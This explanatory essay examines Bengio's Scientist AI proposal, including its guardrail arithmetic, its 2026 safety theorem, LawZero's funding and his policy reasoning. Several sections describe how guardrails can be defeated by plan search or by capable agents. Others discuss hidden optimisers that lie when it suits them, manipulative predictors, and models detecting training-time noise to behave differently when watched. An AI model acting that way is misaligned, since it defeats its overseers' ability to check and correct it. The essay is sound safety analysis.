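Wiblin told Bengio that a database of verified facts might give people trained in the humanities "a bit of a heart attack", since the questions that matter most to people often have no agreed answer. Bengio replied that the particular facts hardly matter. Theorems and program outputs are meant to teach the network the difference between "X is true" and "someone said X". People can later use the first form to ask about politics or psychology, where the data consist almost entirely of what people have said.

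It is quite unclear whether a distinction learned from theorems will carry over to politics. If it doesn't, Bengio expects the Predictor to give probabilities well away from 0 and 1. A worse failure is that, outside mathematics, the network could learn to treat "X is true" as meaning "reputable people say X". Its answers would be confident and usually right, so nobody would notice the mistake until reputable people were wrong about something important.

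Bengio and colleagues respond that training favours short explanations, so it should favour a real fact, which explains many different records at once. If the mushrooms are poisonous, that one fact explains the laboratory's result, the hospital admissions and the warning sign at the edge of the wood, whereas a theory about what people say needs a separate explanation for each. The argument is plausible for mushrooms, which leave physical evidence, but much less so for a question such as what a politician privately intends, where nearly all the evidence is talk. Bengio and colleagues treat it as an assumption to test by experiment, for instance by asking the same question in both forms and comparing the answers.

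### Training that ignores consequences

The other main part of the design is *consequence-invariant training*, which never rewards or selects the Predictor for the effects its answers have on the world. Bengio compares the result to a climate model, which gives the same forecast even if that forecast leads people to do something stupid.

If developers used reinforcement learning to train a system to make its future predictions as accurate as possible, it could gain by making the world easier to predict. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that such a system might lie to get more computing power, or even cause people to kill one another, because a world without people would be easier to predict. Scientist AI would instead learn only from a fixed set of data about the past. It could still learn to predict what would happen if it gave a certain answer, but training would never favour an answer because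 of its effects on the world.

Bengio and colleagues' rule excludes some practices that look innocent. For example, a company might train two versions of the Predictor, release both for a month and keep the one whose forecasts came true more often. If that version's forecasts came true because people believed them and acted on them, the company would have selected an AI for its influence. Under the rule, the company would have to choose between the versions using only the original data. It could add the month's events to the data for a later Predictor, as ordinary observations.

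Some questions have more than one right answer because the answer affects the outcome. If voters trust an AI enough to follow its forecast, it can predict victory for either candidate and be correct. An AI that could choose freely between such answers would be deciding the election. In the 2026 design, the Predictor gets a narrower question with only one answer, such as who would win if the system published a 60% chance for the first candidate. The scaffold then uses written criteria, which outsiders can audit, to decide whether to publish a forecast and which one. Whoever chooses those criteria for a widely trusted AI could still sway an election, but would have to do so openly.

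### What the guardrail blocks

Back in Hollow Wood, suppose an AI agent that writes a newsletter for walkers proposes to reprint the hiker's tip. Few readers will go and pick the mushrooms, so the Predictor puts the probability of a serious poisoning at 0.02 if the newsletter prints the tip and 0.001 if it doesn't. The guardrail converts each probability *p* into log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and takes the difference:

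ln(0.02/0.98) − ln(0.001/0.999) ≈ −3.9 + 6.9 = 3.0

If the threshold is 1, the guardrail blocks the tip. A difference of 1 means that an action multiplies the odds of harm by about 2.7, and the tip multiplies them by about 20.

The 2025 paper's simpler rule blocked an answer whenever the probability of harm was above a set level. In a hospital, the guardrail would block every treatment recommendation for a patient who is likely to die whatever the doctors do, because the probability of harm is high under every treatment. The 2026 rule counts only the harm that an answer or action adds, but its way of measuring this gives some odd results, as these invented cases show.

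| Probability of harm with the action | Without it | Increase in log-odds | Result at a threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.001 | 3.0 | Blocked |
| 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.7 | Allowed |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.8 | Allowed |

The guardrail allows the last action even though it adds 20 percentage points of risk, ten times the total risk of the newsletter's tip. A limit on log-odds is stricter for harms that were very unlikely than for harms that were already likely. That suits Bengio's purpose, since the catastrophes he worries about are rare. For more ordinary dangers, a designer would probably also want to limit how many percentage points of risk an action may add.

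Risk can also build up over a series of small steps. Suppose an agent takes ten actions in a row, each of which raises the log-odds of harm by 0.9 compared with the situation just before it. The guardrail allows every one. If the increases add together, the probability of harm goes from 0.001 to about 0.89. Bengio and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest a fixed risk budget for a whole series of outputs, but leave the details to later work.

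The rule was written for an AI that can either give an answer or withhold it, on the assumption that withholding is the cautious choice. An agent needs a safe fallback for each situation. This is easy when the agent is writing a newsletter and can leave out a tip, but for an agent that controls a hospital ventilator, doing nothing could be the most harmful action available.

People use ordinary language to tell the guardrail what counts as harm. This is an advantage over methods that need a mathematical definition of harm, because nobody has one that covers human society. But ordinary language is vague, so the 2025 paper proposed blocking an action if it would be too dangerous on any sufficiently plausible reading of the safety rule. This is cautious, but with a rule as broad as "do not harm the customer", it could block a lot of ordinary business. Bengio thinks society should decide how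 much risk to accept for each kind of harm.

### Would a useful tool stay a tool?

The main objection to this approach predates it. In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued that AI systems which only advise people will lose out to systems that act, because customers want the job done and having a person approve every step is slow and expensive. A program that recommends share trades to a person cannot compete with one that trades in milliseconds. Branwen also argued that agents will be more intelligent, because they can choose which data to collect and which calculations are worth running, and so learn faster.

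Companies have turned language models into agents as fast as they could, which supports the argument about customers. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues described how the same could happen to Scientist AI. A user could write a program that repeatedly asks the AI what an agent would do to reach some goal, carries out the answer, and feeds back what happened, much as AutoGPT did with a language model. They proposed that a guardrail check such questions and answers, and said that laws and treaties would be needed to prevent what the guardrail could not.

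*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how this could happen without any such program. Someone asks how to cure cancer, and the AI answers with a list of steps, one of which is to build an AI agent that will find the cure. The AI has not acted or lied. A guardrail might block the answer, but only if the Predictor recognised that the agent would be dangerous.

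A commenter on LessWrong's page for *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* questioned the distinction between agentic and non-agentic AI. An AI that rates chess moves looks like a harmless classifier, but it becomes a chess player as soon as someone calls its outputs "moves", although nothing inside it has changed. The commenter is right, so "non-agentic" describes how people use a system as well as how they built it. Bengio's case is better if it rests on where the goals come from. The person who turns the move-rater into a player gives it a goal that anyone can read, which is to make the best-rated move. Bengio fears that today's training could produce goals inside the network that nobody wrote down and nobody can find.

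A goal that everyone can read may still be a bad one. An agent built on an honest Predictor would therefore rely heavily on the guardrail to catch the harm in its instructions, and the guardrail will sometimes be wrong.

### Building an agent after all

When Wiblin asked him about agents in April 2026, Bengio conceded that the way he had presented Scientist AI "could have been better". He had focused a lot on predictors without goals, while the world was demanding and building agents. He told 80,000 Hours that the guardrail was useful in the short term, but that the next step in his research was an agent with the same kind of safety guarantee as the Predictor.

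In an April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio had already suggested that AI without agency might be a path towards safe agents (Bengio, 2025). The change also fits the policy in his 2023 post, which would have allowed powerful autonomous AI once someone had proved it safe.

The agent would choose actions by querying the Predictor. Suppose a company wants to free up space on its servers. Deleting old log files has a 90% chance of freeing enough space and almost no chance of serious damage. Deleting the backups has a 99% chance of freeing enough, but a 30% chance of disaster. The scaffold gets the probability that each action will meet both the user's goal and the safety goal, and it deletes the logs because that probability is higher for them. Nobody has trained the system by trial and error to free up disk space, so it has had no chance to learn tricks for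 doing so.

A guardrail that is almost always right can still fail when a search through many plans finds its mistakes. Suppose the scaffold considers 100,000 harmful plans and the guardrail correctly rejects 99.9% of them. The remaining 100 get through. If breaking the rules makes a plan more likely to succeed, as it often does, a search for the most successful plan will tend to pick one of those 100. The tricks people use to get forbidden answers out of chatbots work in the same way.

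Bengio offered two remedies. In the first, the Predictor would estimate how far each of its answers can be trusted, and the guardrail would reject any action whose risk it could not judge reliably. In the second, the same network would choose and check actions, and its training would keep it from favouring actions in areas where its estimates of harm were poor. Both remedies work when the network's estimates show that it might be wrong, but they do little about a danger that it misjudges with high confidence. Because the same network chooses and checks actions, its check would repeat the misjudgement.

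He was blunter about guardrails for agents that someone else has trained. If an agent is working to defeat the guardrail, he said, the case is "hopeless", because no guardrail will be perfect. But companies would first use Scientist AI to check agents trained separately by reinforcement learning. The guardrail would probably stop many careless or clumsy actions, but it would be least reliable against a very capable agent that had learned how it responds, the kind Bengio most wants to stop. The 2025 paper therefore required a guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it checks. Wiblin estimated that this would roughly double a company's computing costs, and Bengio agreed.

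Branwen claimed that agents learn faster, and Bengio implicitly accepted that acting helps a system learn. He expects Scientist AI to be more capable than today's models because it would reason in explicit steps and learn cause and effect. It could also learn practical skills from records of other agents' actions and the results, without any trial and error of its own, though someone would have to run agents to produce those records. When Wiblin asked about experiments, Bengio said that an agent built on the Predictor could choose the most informative ones, relying on a guardrail to keep them from hurting anyone.

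The July 2026 paper, published three months after the interview, does not settle whether it can. Bengio and colleagues accept that the whole system may be an agent even if the Predictor is not. Their safety theorem covers only the Predictor's own unintended goals, and they list the safety of agents built on it as future work.

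## What has been proved and built of Scientist AI?

Bengio and his colleagues have proved a theorem about Scientist AI, but the 2026 paper that contains it reports no experiments. The theorem puts an upper limit on the probability that training will produce a dangerous Predictor, but the limit is the product of two numbers that nobody can yet measure.

### The 2024 forerunner

The team started with an easier problem, in which several theories fit the evidence and one of them is true, but nobody knows which. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compared this to a committee of wise people who each predict how likely an action is to cause harm. If one unidentified member is right, the safe policy is to go by the most pessimistic prediction. Some theories are more credible than others, so the guardrail drops those that the evidence has made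 too implausible and uses the highest predicted probability of harm among the rest.

The proof shows that the true theory very probably stays among those the guardrail consults, in which case the real risk is no higher than the worst prediction. This requires that the true theory had a prior probability above zero and that the cutoff for dropping theories is low enough. How low depends on the true theory's prior, which nobody knows. Suppose that prior was one in a million and the designers accept a 1% chance that the guarantee fails. The cutoff must then be below 0.01 × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻⁸. A guardrail that consults theories this improbable will often find one that predicts disaster.

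The team saw this happen in a small game. An agent chose among ten slot machines whose average payouts depended on a hidden pattern of ten zeros and ones, so there were 1,024 possible theories. A payout above a set limit made the machine explode and ended the game, so pursuing reward conflicted with safety. Each game lasted at most 25 pulls, and the team averaged results over 10,000 games. With a very low cutoff, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent was safe but earned little. With a high cutoff, the guardrail rarely intervened and the agent often caused an explosion. With cutoffs in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged the theories' predictions.

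Even a guardrail using the true theory did badly when it allowed any pull with up to a 10% risk of explosion. If every pull carried a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 pulls would be 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%.

Bengio and colleagues ended with a list of unsolved problems. They needed an efficient way to estimate the posterior for realistic theories, and a way to turn a safety rule written in ordinary language into a statement that can be given a probability. They also needed to stop an agent from finding loopholes in a risk estimate learned by a neural network. The 2026 theorem concerns the related worry that the network making the estimate could itself be the source of the danger.

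### What the 2026 theorem says

A perfectly trained Predictor would give the Bayesian posterior. Real training falls short of that, and a great many imperfect networks are about equally far from the posterior. Most of them would make scattered mistakes, but a few might make the specific mistakes that let a harmful plan past the guardrail. The theorem is about the chance that training produces one of those few.

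Designers choose a harmful event, such as an AI copying itself to an outside server, and a limit on the added risk they will accept. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor *dangerous* if using it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of the event by more than that limit, compared with withholding every answer. They measure the increase over the whole period of use, since many small increases can add up.

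*Loss* is the score that training tries to lower. Here it measures how far a Predictor's answers are from the posterior, and only the posterior itself scores zero. The proof sorts Predictors into narrow bands of similar loss and uses two quantities:

- **R_shell** is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band, among networks with random settings, before any training.
- **C_bad** is the largest factor by which training can raise that share within a band.

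The paper's Theorem 5.26 states that, at every step of training,

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The proof is short. In any band, the share of dangerous Predictors starts at R_shell or less, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad, so the share after training is at most R_shell × C_bad. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it can't exceed that product either.

Suppose R_shell is 10⁻¹², or one in a trillion. If training can raise the share at most 10,000-fold, the bound is 10⁻⁸, or one in a hundred million. If training can raise it up to 10¹¹-fold, the bound is 0.1, which is too high for a system that might cause a catastrophe. The theorem holds in both cases because it only requires C_bad to be finite.

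So the theorem's practical value depends entirely on the size of the two numbers, and by the paper's own account, neither can be computed directly in practice. Sampling would also be impractical. Showing that a band's share of dangerous Predictors is below 10⁻¹² would take about three trillion random Predictors from that band, by the rule of 3/*p* for trials without a failure.

The low-loss bands, where a well-trained Predictor belongs, are the hardest to sample because a network with random settings almost never lands there. R_shell therefore partly describes networks that hardly anyone will ever see. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing methods that physicists use to estimate how common rare states are. They also point out that finding many dangerous Predictors in one band could refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not confirm it.

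### Why training is not supposed to find the dangerous ones

If developers reward an AI whenever users follow its advice, a slightly manipulative version scores slightly better. Training then strengthens the manipulation, and the next version goes a little further. Training can find a very rare manipulator because each step towards it earns more reward. Bengio and colleagues compare a harmful outcome that is difficult to achieve to a needle in a haystack, which a search reliably finds only if something signals that it is getting closer.

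Consequence-invariant training removes that signal because it never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers. The argument for a small C_bad is that training could then favour dangerous Predictors only by accident, if danger happened to correlate with something else that training responds to.

The formal definition of consequence-invariance relies on symmetry. The paper's example is a number that moves up or down one step at a time. The published forecast affects the direction, so a Predictor could use its forecasts to steer the number to, say, +5. Swapping up and down everywhere turns this Predictor into one that steers to −5. When the past gives no reason to expect one direction over the other, training cannot select for the Predictor that reaches +5 over the one that reaches −5.

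Bengio and colleagues also point out that the symmetry does not rule out a Predictor that steers the number to 0, because such a Predictor is its own mirror image. More generally, the protection grows with the number of equally likely alternatives to the harmful event, but they do not analyse how many there would be. That is a serious gap, because it is hard to say what the mirror image of a coup or a pandemic would be.

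They do propose a way to check for accidents. Researchers could take Predictors with similar loss and test whether anything available to the training procedure, such as the size of its corrections, predicts which ones are dangerous. If it does, C_bad may be large. Researchers could try this on small networks with a harmless stand-in for the harmful event, and the result would be more useful than further argument about what training is likely to do.

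### Why dangerous Predictors are supposed to be rare

The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many mistakes that fit together. In one of the paper's examples, a Predictor checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. For 100 healthy users to be harmed gradually, the Predictor might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If one Predictor in a hundred would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

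Bengio and colleagues say that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But without independence, there is no reason to expect a figure nearly that small. A network's mistakes often have a common cause. A Predictor that had wrongly learned that agreeing with a troubled person always helps would approve flattering replies to every user. If one Predictor in a hundred had learned this, the dangerous share could be about one in a hundred.

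The paper accepts that a systematic misunderstanding of this kind would make a Predictor dangerous, but argues that such misunderstandings are rare because they would conflict with other things the Predictor has learned. That may well be true of crude errors, but people have plenty of subtle false beliefs that are consistent with everything else they know.

An appendix makes the argument geometrically instead, treating a Predictor's total error as an arrow in a space with one axis for each question it might get. Predictors in the same band have arrows of similar length that point in different directions. As an example with invented numbers, there might be a million questions, of which 10,000 matter to a harmful plan. In the simplest case, where the arrow is equally likely to point in any direction, an average of 1% of its squared length lies along the axes for those 10,000 questions.

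If the plan works only when half of it lies there, the paper's formula puts the probability below e⁻⁸⁰⁷⁰⁰⁰. If 2% is enough, the limit is about e⁻¹⁹⁵⁷. Both limits are tiny, but the formula multiplies them by corrections, mainly for the accidental effects of training and for the number of ways to carry out the plan. Bengio and colleagues expect the exponents of these corrections to grow with the number of coordinated mistakes. If the corrections came to e¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, the first limit would still be tiny, but the second would be far above 1 and so would not constrain the probability.

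### Four objections and the paper's replies

A *hidden optimiser* is a goal-seeking process that forms inside a network although nobody trained for it. It might predict honestly almost all the time and lie only when that served its goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that, wherever the lies come from, the network would need a coordinated pattern of wrong answers to cause the harm, and such a pattern is rare to begin with and not rewarded by training. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long plan harder to carry out.

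This reply is weaker than it looks, because a single compact mechanism can coordinate any number of lies. The Predictor must also learn to model people who plan and deceive, so even an honest Predictor would have much of the necessary machinery. The rare part would be a connection between that machinery and the Predictor's own answers, and counting wrong answers does not show how rare that is.

A second worry is that the network knows something it doesn't express. AI safety researchers call the problem of extracting this knowledge "eliciting latent knowledge". The design addresses it by making the Predictor reason through explicit statements in ordinary language and assign each a probability. An explanation that sounded good but did not support its conclusion would break the rules of probability, and training would penalise it. The paper acknowledges that this is only a partial solution,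 because a network may hold beliefs it cannot put into words. According to the summary of a talk by Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, the system "may withhold knowledge, but it won't lie."

Withholding can be dangerous in a guardrail, though. The 2026 rule compares the probability of harm if the agent takes an action with the probability if it doesn't. Suppose the Predictor fails to express what it knows about a chemical and gives 30% in both cases. The difference is zero, so the guardrail lets the agent release the chemical. The paper advises abstaining when uncertainty is large, which would help, but the rule analysed in the theorem has no separate test for uncertainty.

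The third objection is that nobody can calculate an exact posterior over every theory that language can express. Bengio and colleagues answer that the network only has to approximate it, that accuracy improves with more computing power, and that designers can leave a safety margin for the remaining error. Designers would need to know how large the error is to set that margin, but the paper leaves the effects of limited data and computing power to later work.

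Finally, the data may contain no sign of a hazard. The theorem defines danger by what the posterior predicts, which can differ from what happens. Refrigerator makers adopted chlorofluorocarbons around 1930 because they were much less toxic and flammable than the alternatives, and scientists worked out only in 1974 that these chemicals could destroy the ozone layer. A perfect Predictor trained on everything known in 1935 would probably have approved them, and the Predictor would not have been dangerous by the theorem's definition. The paper acknowledges that its theorems do not settle whether the data are good enough to reveal the relevant hazards.

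### What the theorem does not cover

The paper limits its safety claim to unintended goals in a single Predictor. It excludes several other ways in which things could go wrong:

- people who deliberately use an honest Predictor to do harm
- honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power
- questions and documents written to trick the system
- a prior or dataset that someone has rigged
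- agents built on top of the Predictor
- several Predictors that affect one another

It also leaves designers to decide what counts as harm, and calls this a very difficult question.

A guardrail for today's agents would immediately run into at least one of these exclusions. An agent seeking approval for an action has an incentive to describe it misleadingly, and the theorem does not cover misleading questions. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect some resistance to such descriptions, such as the fact that the system records untrusted text as something a source said, but they have not shown how much.

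LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, mentions misuse, honest mistakes and agents built on top of the Predictor, but not the other three exclusions. It says that the case rests on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee. But it quotes Iulian Serban, LawZero's head of research and development, calling Scientist AI "the ideal solution for monitoring and guard-railing frontier AI systems". The paper does not support "ideal", because it does not compare Scientist AI with any other guardrail.

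### What outsiders have said

Outside comment has mostly been about the design, not the theorem's two numbers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) uses Scientist AI as its example of safety by design and calls it the most holistic such framework its authors knew of. It describes the approach as a "safety bet" in which researchers hope to put growing capability into explanation and prediction instead of open-ended action. *AI Safety* (September 2026) treats the Predictor as one part of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls. Those additions are sensible even if the theorem's premises hold, given how much the theorem leaves out.

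The LessWrong post *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* is more hostile. It was written about the earlier design, but one of its objections also applies to the new one. The post argues that an AI that never acts cannot learn how the world works, because data alone can show that two things go together without showing which causes the other. A reader replied that simple assumptions help a lot, such as that causes generally come before effects. The 2026 design adopts that assumption, and its training data would also include the results of other people's experiments, in which someone did act. The objection is therefore too strong as a general claim, though it has some force in new fields where nobody has done the experiments.

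### What LawZero has built and published

LawZero's *Research* page featured three papers in late November 2026, and none reports a test of a trained Scientist AI Predictor. One is the 2025 research plan. Another, *By not desiring*, is a non-technical overview that compares the AI to laws of physics such as gravity, which holds planets in orbit and drops apples on people without preferring either result.

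The third paper does report an experiment, but on ordinary language models. Damiano Fornasiere, Mirko Bronzi and colleagues, including Bengio, tested Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). While a model processed a chosen sentence, they disturbed its activations, the signals passing through the network, by either blanking some out (a technique called dropout) or adding random noise. They then asked the model multiple-choice questions, such as which sentence had been disturbed.

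All the models could easily tell which sentence had been interfered with, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn to tell dropout from noise after seeing some labelled examples. Qwen3-32B did better than chance even without examples, and its accuracy rose as the interference grew stronger.

LawZero takes this as a possible warning, because developers have used dropout during training and sometimes add noise when a model is in use. A model that could distinguish the two might be able to detect whether it was in training, regardless of its prompt. The finding supports Bengio's complaint that today's models can behave well during training or testing and differently at other times, but it isn't evidence that his alternative would work.

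The 2024 slot-machine game, with its 1,024 theories, is still the closest thing to a test of Bengio's guardrail. The 2026 paper suggests starting with further training of an existing language model using the Scientist AI method, which would be cheaper than training a Predictor from scratch. Researchers could then compare the new model's honesty and reasoning with the original's.

### Money and governance

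Hemmadi (2025) reports in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* that LawZero launched in June 2025 with US$30 million and had more than US$35 million by August, after a grant from the Gates Foundation. The 2026 paper also acknowledges the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. In July 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) said would be essential for training and evaluating core parts of Scientist AI at scale.

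Canada and Germany made by far the largest commitment on 16 September 2026, pledging LawZero up to 300 million Canadian dollars (a little over US$200 million), as LawZero (2026) announced. Soltys (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that the money will pay for an office in Berlin and a partnership to provide computing power within Canada.

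Bengio is LawZero's scientific director and shares its presidency with Sam Ramadori, the executive director. Maria Eitel, who founded the Nike Foundation, chairs the board. Its members include the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who signed the pause letter, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court.

LawZero is less independent of business and government than Bengio, in 2023, wanted such laboratories to be. It is a nonprofit, but it now depends heavily on two governments and has accepted help from the company that sells most of the chips for the AI race. Neither fact shows that anyone has influenced its research. The board would matter most if a government wanted to use Scientist AI for its military or intelligence services, a kind of misuse that the theorem does not prevent.

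### Will it come too late or cost too much?

Scientist AI could work as designed and still make no difference if companies build much more powerful agents first. Bengio told Wiblin in April 2026 that LawZero needed more computing power and staff, and had to speed up its engineering over the next year or two. Training a frontier-scale version would cost billions of dollars, according to the interview's summary. The Canadian and German commitment would cover about a tenth of that cost even if it were only US$2 billion.

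Bengio says LawZero could use the same kinds of network and most of the same data as today's companies, but change the form of the data and the goal of training. A company that already spends billions on each new model could therefore build a Scientist AI for roughly what it spends now. Sorting the data would cost extra, but the risk of falling behind if the method failed might matter more to the company.

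Wiblin doubted Bengio's claim that the design might also be more capable, since companies would then have put more money into it. Bengio replied that the companies did not really understand what he was doing, and conceded that he hadn't yet published the mathematics. He also said that fierce competition kept them focused entirely on small improvements to their current methods. Wiblin suggested that a company losing the race might gamble on something different, and Bengio found this plausible, though neither named a candidate.

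Bengio can no longer use the first excuse, that the mathematics was unpublished, because it came out in July. But mathematics about safety was unlikely to persuade a company worried about its rivals. Such a company would want to see a Predictor that performs as well as an ordinary model of the same size, and the 2026 paper contains only an argument that this should be possible.

The guardrail could arrive much sooner than a frontier-scale Predictor, since LawZero can make an early version from an existing language model. But the 2026 paper specifies a Predictor that does *not* start from such a model, which would carry over whatever it had learned from imitating people. The theorem therefore wouldn't apply to the early version, and the version it would apply to needs the billions. A guardrail without a proof could still be better than the guardrails companies use now, but LawZero would have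 to show this by testing it against them.

When Wiblin asked about time, Bengio said that with stakes this high it would be foolish to put all the money into one approach, and that he saw no better path. He did not promise to be fast enough. His argument is a convincing case for funding LawZero, because its budget is small compared with what companies spend on AI, and even a failed attempt might show which of the theorem's premises was wrong. But the argument does not justify a government relaxing its rules in the expectation that Scientist AI will be ready when it is needed.

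## What reasons does he give for the change in emphasis?

Bengio gives four reasons for putting his effort into Scientist AI and international agreements. Competition puts anyone who holds back alone at a disadvantage, he believes he has found a technical solution, he now thinks concentration of power is the more likely catastrophe, and the stakes justify trying several approaches at once. He gave these reasons in 2026 while explaining his research and his fears, not in answer to a question about the pause letter. Whether they explain a change since 2023 depends on when he first held each view.

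### Has he ever called the pause a mistake?

Bengio does not appear ever to have said publicly that the pause letter was a mistake. In his statement in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), he called the alarm about AI "the correct reaction" and did not mention the pause. In January 2026 he told Fortune at length how his outlook had changed, and again did not disown the letter.

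Bengio has not explicitly called a pause unrealistic either, though he has come close. In April 2023 he thought the hope of persuading the companies was "slim", and in September 2026 he told the UN Security Council that they could slow down but that "we shouldn't count on it". Both remarks are predictions about what companies will do, and neither implies that it is wrong to ask them. He already had low expectations when he signed the letter, so they cannot explain why he changed his mind afterwards.

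In his October 2026 letter to employees of AI companies, Bengio expresses regret about having been too slow, wondering whether the world would be better off if he and his colleagues had listened much earlier to the people who warned them.

He may also have stopped asking for a pause for a practical reason, though this is an inference. By late September 2023 the letter's six months had passed, so anyone who still wanted a pause would have had to write a new demand.

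### Competition

In April 2026 Bengio told 80,000 Hours that it is "locally rational" for AI companies to take risks they would otherwise avoid. A company that put safety first would sometimes have to hold back a dangerous model, and would then fall out of the race and become irrelevant. He likened this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

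In this example, companies A and B each choose whether to slow down or race. The payoffs are invented, and higher numbers are better.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If company B slows down, company A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down too. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 if both had slowed down. A promise to slow down doesn't help, because each company would gain by breaking it.

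If a regulator takes 2 points from any company that races, a lone racer gets 2 instead of 4, and two racers get 0 each instead of 2. A company that slows down still gets 3 if the other slows down and 1 if the other races, so slowing down is now the better choice in both cases.

The penalty has to be likely as well as large. If the regulator caught only a third of the companies that raced, a penalty of 2 would lower a racer's payoff by about 0.7 points on average, and racing would be worthwhile again.

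This is a good argument for rules that bind everyone, and for not expecting much from a voluntary pause. It is also a problem for the treaties he proposes, because countries compete too and no regulator has authority over them. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that governments are unwilling to regulate because they fear giving other countries an advantage. He told the World Economic Forum's podcast in January 2026 that countries should start discussing how each could verify what the others were doing, and admitted that these were "not easy questions".

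Competition explains the kind of rules Bengio wants, but not a change since 2023, because he had already complained in his April 2023 post that less cautious companies had an advantage.

He has also been inconsistent about how much choice the race leaves companies. In April 2026 he said that "they don't have a choice", because they do not know how to stay competitive with strong guarantees of safety. In September he told the Security Council that the race "is not a law of nature" and results from choices the companies make. The example reconciles the two statements to some extent, since A is always free to slow down but loses by it. The difference in emphasis may come from the audience. In April he was explaining why companies needed a better technical option, and in September he was telling governments not to accept the race as an excuse.

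The payoffs also depend on what the racers believe. A lone racer gets 4 only if it stays in control of what it builds. If A expected disasters from racing to lower its payoff by more than 1 point, it would slow down without a regulator. In October 2026 Bengio wrote that the United States, China and the companies are all unprepared to build AI safely. If he could convince the companies of this, the dilemma would largely disappear.

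### A technical solution

Three years ago Bengio felt "desperate" about where AI was heading, because he "had no notion of how we could fix the problem" (Goldman, 2026). In the same Fortune article, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, published on 15 January, he said his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. He was now very confident that people could build AI without hidden goals, and increasingly confident that they could do it within "a reasonable number of years". He admitted that few of the researchers and organisations concerned with catastrophic risk agreed with him.

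In April he told 80,000 Hours that his optimism came from about eight months of mathematical work, in which he turned intuitions he had held for almost two years into precise conditions for safety. That work led to the theorem published in July, but nobody can yet measure the theorem's two crucial numbers.

By this account, the mathematics dates from about August 2025. The pause was already missing from his September 2023 statement, and he launched LawZero in June 2025, so his new confidence cannot have caused either. He published the first sketch of his design in May 2023, a few months after the winter when he had no idea how to fix the problem. The confidence explains why he works so hard on Scientist AI now. He told Wiblin that it takes basically all his time apart from policy work.

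A technical solution would also change the companies' incentives, which is probably his best reason for concentrating on it. In the example, a company that slows down gets only 1 against a company that races, because it falls behind. If safe AI were as capable as unsafe AI, a careful company could keep up, and Bengio thinks most companies would then choose to be careful. He agreed with Wiblin that this would depend on the cost.

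A demonstrably safe way to build capable AI would also make regulation easier. Governments fear that safety rules would stop their own companies while foreign rivals carried on. With a safe method available, a government could forbid the unsafe ones without shutting down its industry. Bengio would still want rules, because some companies would do the wrong thing even then.

These reasons don't weaken the case for a pause, because a delay is more useful if researchers are a few years from a solution than if they have no idea where to look. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an early guardrail would reduce the risks somewhat and allow more time for the full design, and added, "that's what we need right now: time." In case he doesn't get it, he wants an "anytime answer", meaning that LawZero should have something usable whenever time runs out, with stronger guarantees the longer it has had. At Davos,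 where he recorded the World Economic Forum interview, he said he really thought there was a solution, but that whether there was enough time to build and deploy it was "another question".

### Concentration of power

Bengio told Wiblin in April 2026 that a small group using AI to build a dictatorship, eventually a worldwide one, was "probably even more likely" than loss of control. When Wiblin, surprised, asked whether he thought it was more likely now, Bengio explained that he could now see a way to avoid losing control. He did not say that dictatorship had become more likely.

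The ranking can therefore change even if the danger of dictatorship stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he had put the chance of losing control at 20% and the chance of an AI dictatorship at 10%. If Scientist AI reduced the chance of losing control to 5%, dictatorship would become the more likely catastrophe.

But Scientist AI can only reduce the risk if the companies that build the most powerful systems use it. If they don't, the chance of losing control stays at 20% and the old ranking holds. Bengio limited his claim to *unintended* loss of control. Someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail or tell the AI to "fend for yourself".

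The published summary of Wiblin's interview with Bengio describes both catastrophic misuse and concentration of power as perhaps more likely than accidental loss of control. When Bengio makes this comparison in the interview, he mentions only concentration of power.

A technical fix can't prevent this danger, because the AI would be doing what its owners wanted. Bengio told Goldman that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons". He expects LawZero's board to help decide whom to work with and how to share the research, so that it does not become "a tool of domination". At Davos he said the politics of AI worried him more than the technical problem.

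A temporary pause would not solve the problem either, because the same few companies and two countries would still be ahead when training resumed. In a 2026 conversation with The Atlantic's chief executive, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI geopolitics*, Bengio said that the present path leads to a world with "two countries calling the shots", and asked how everyone else could have a say. Because of this worry, he wants a treaty that covers domination and the sharing of benefits as well as safety.

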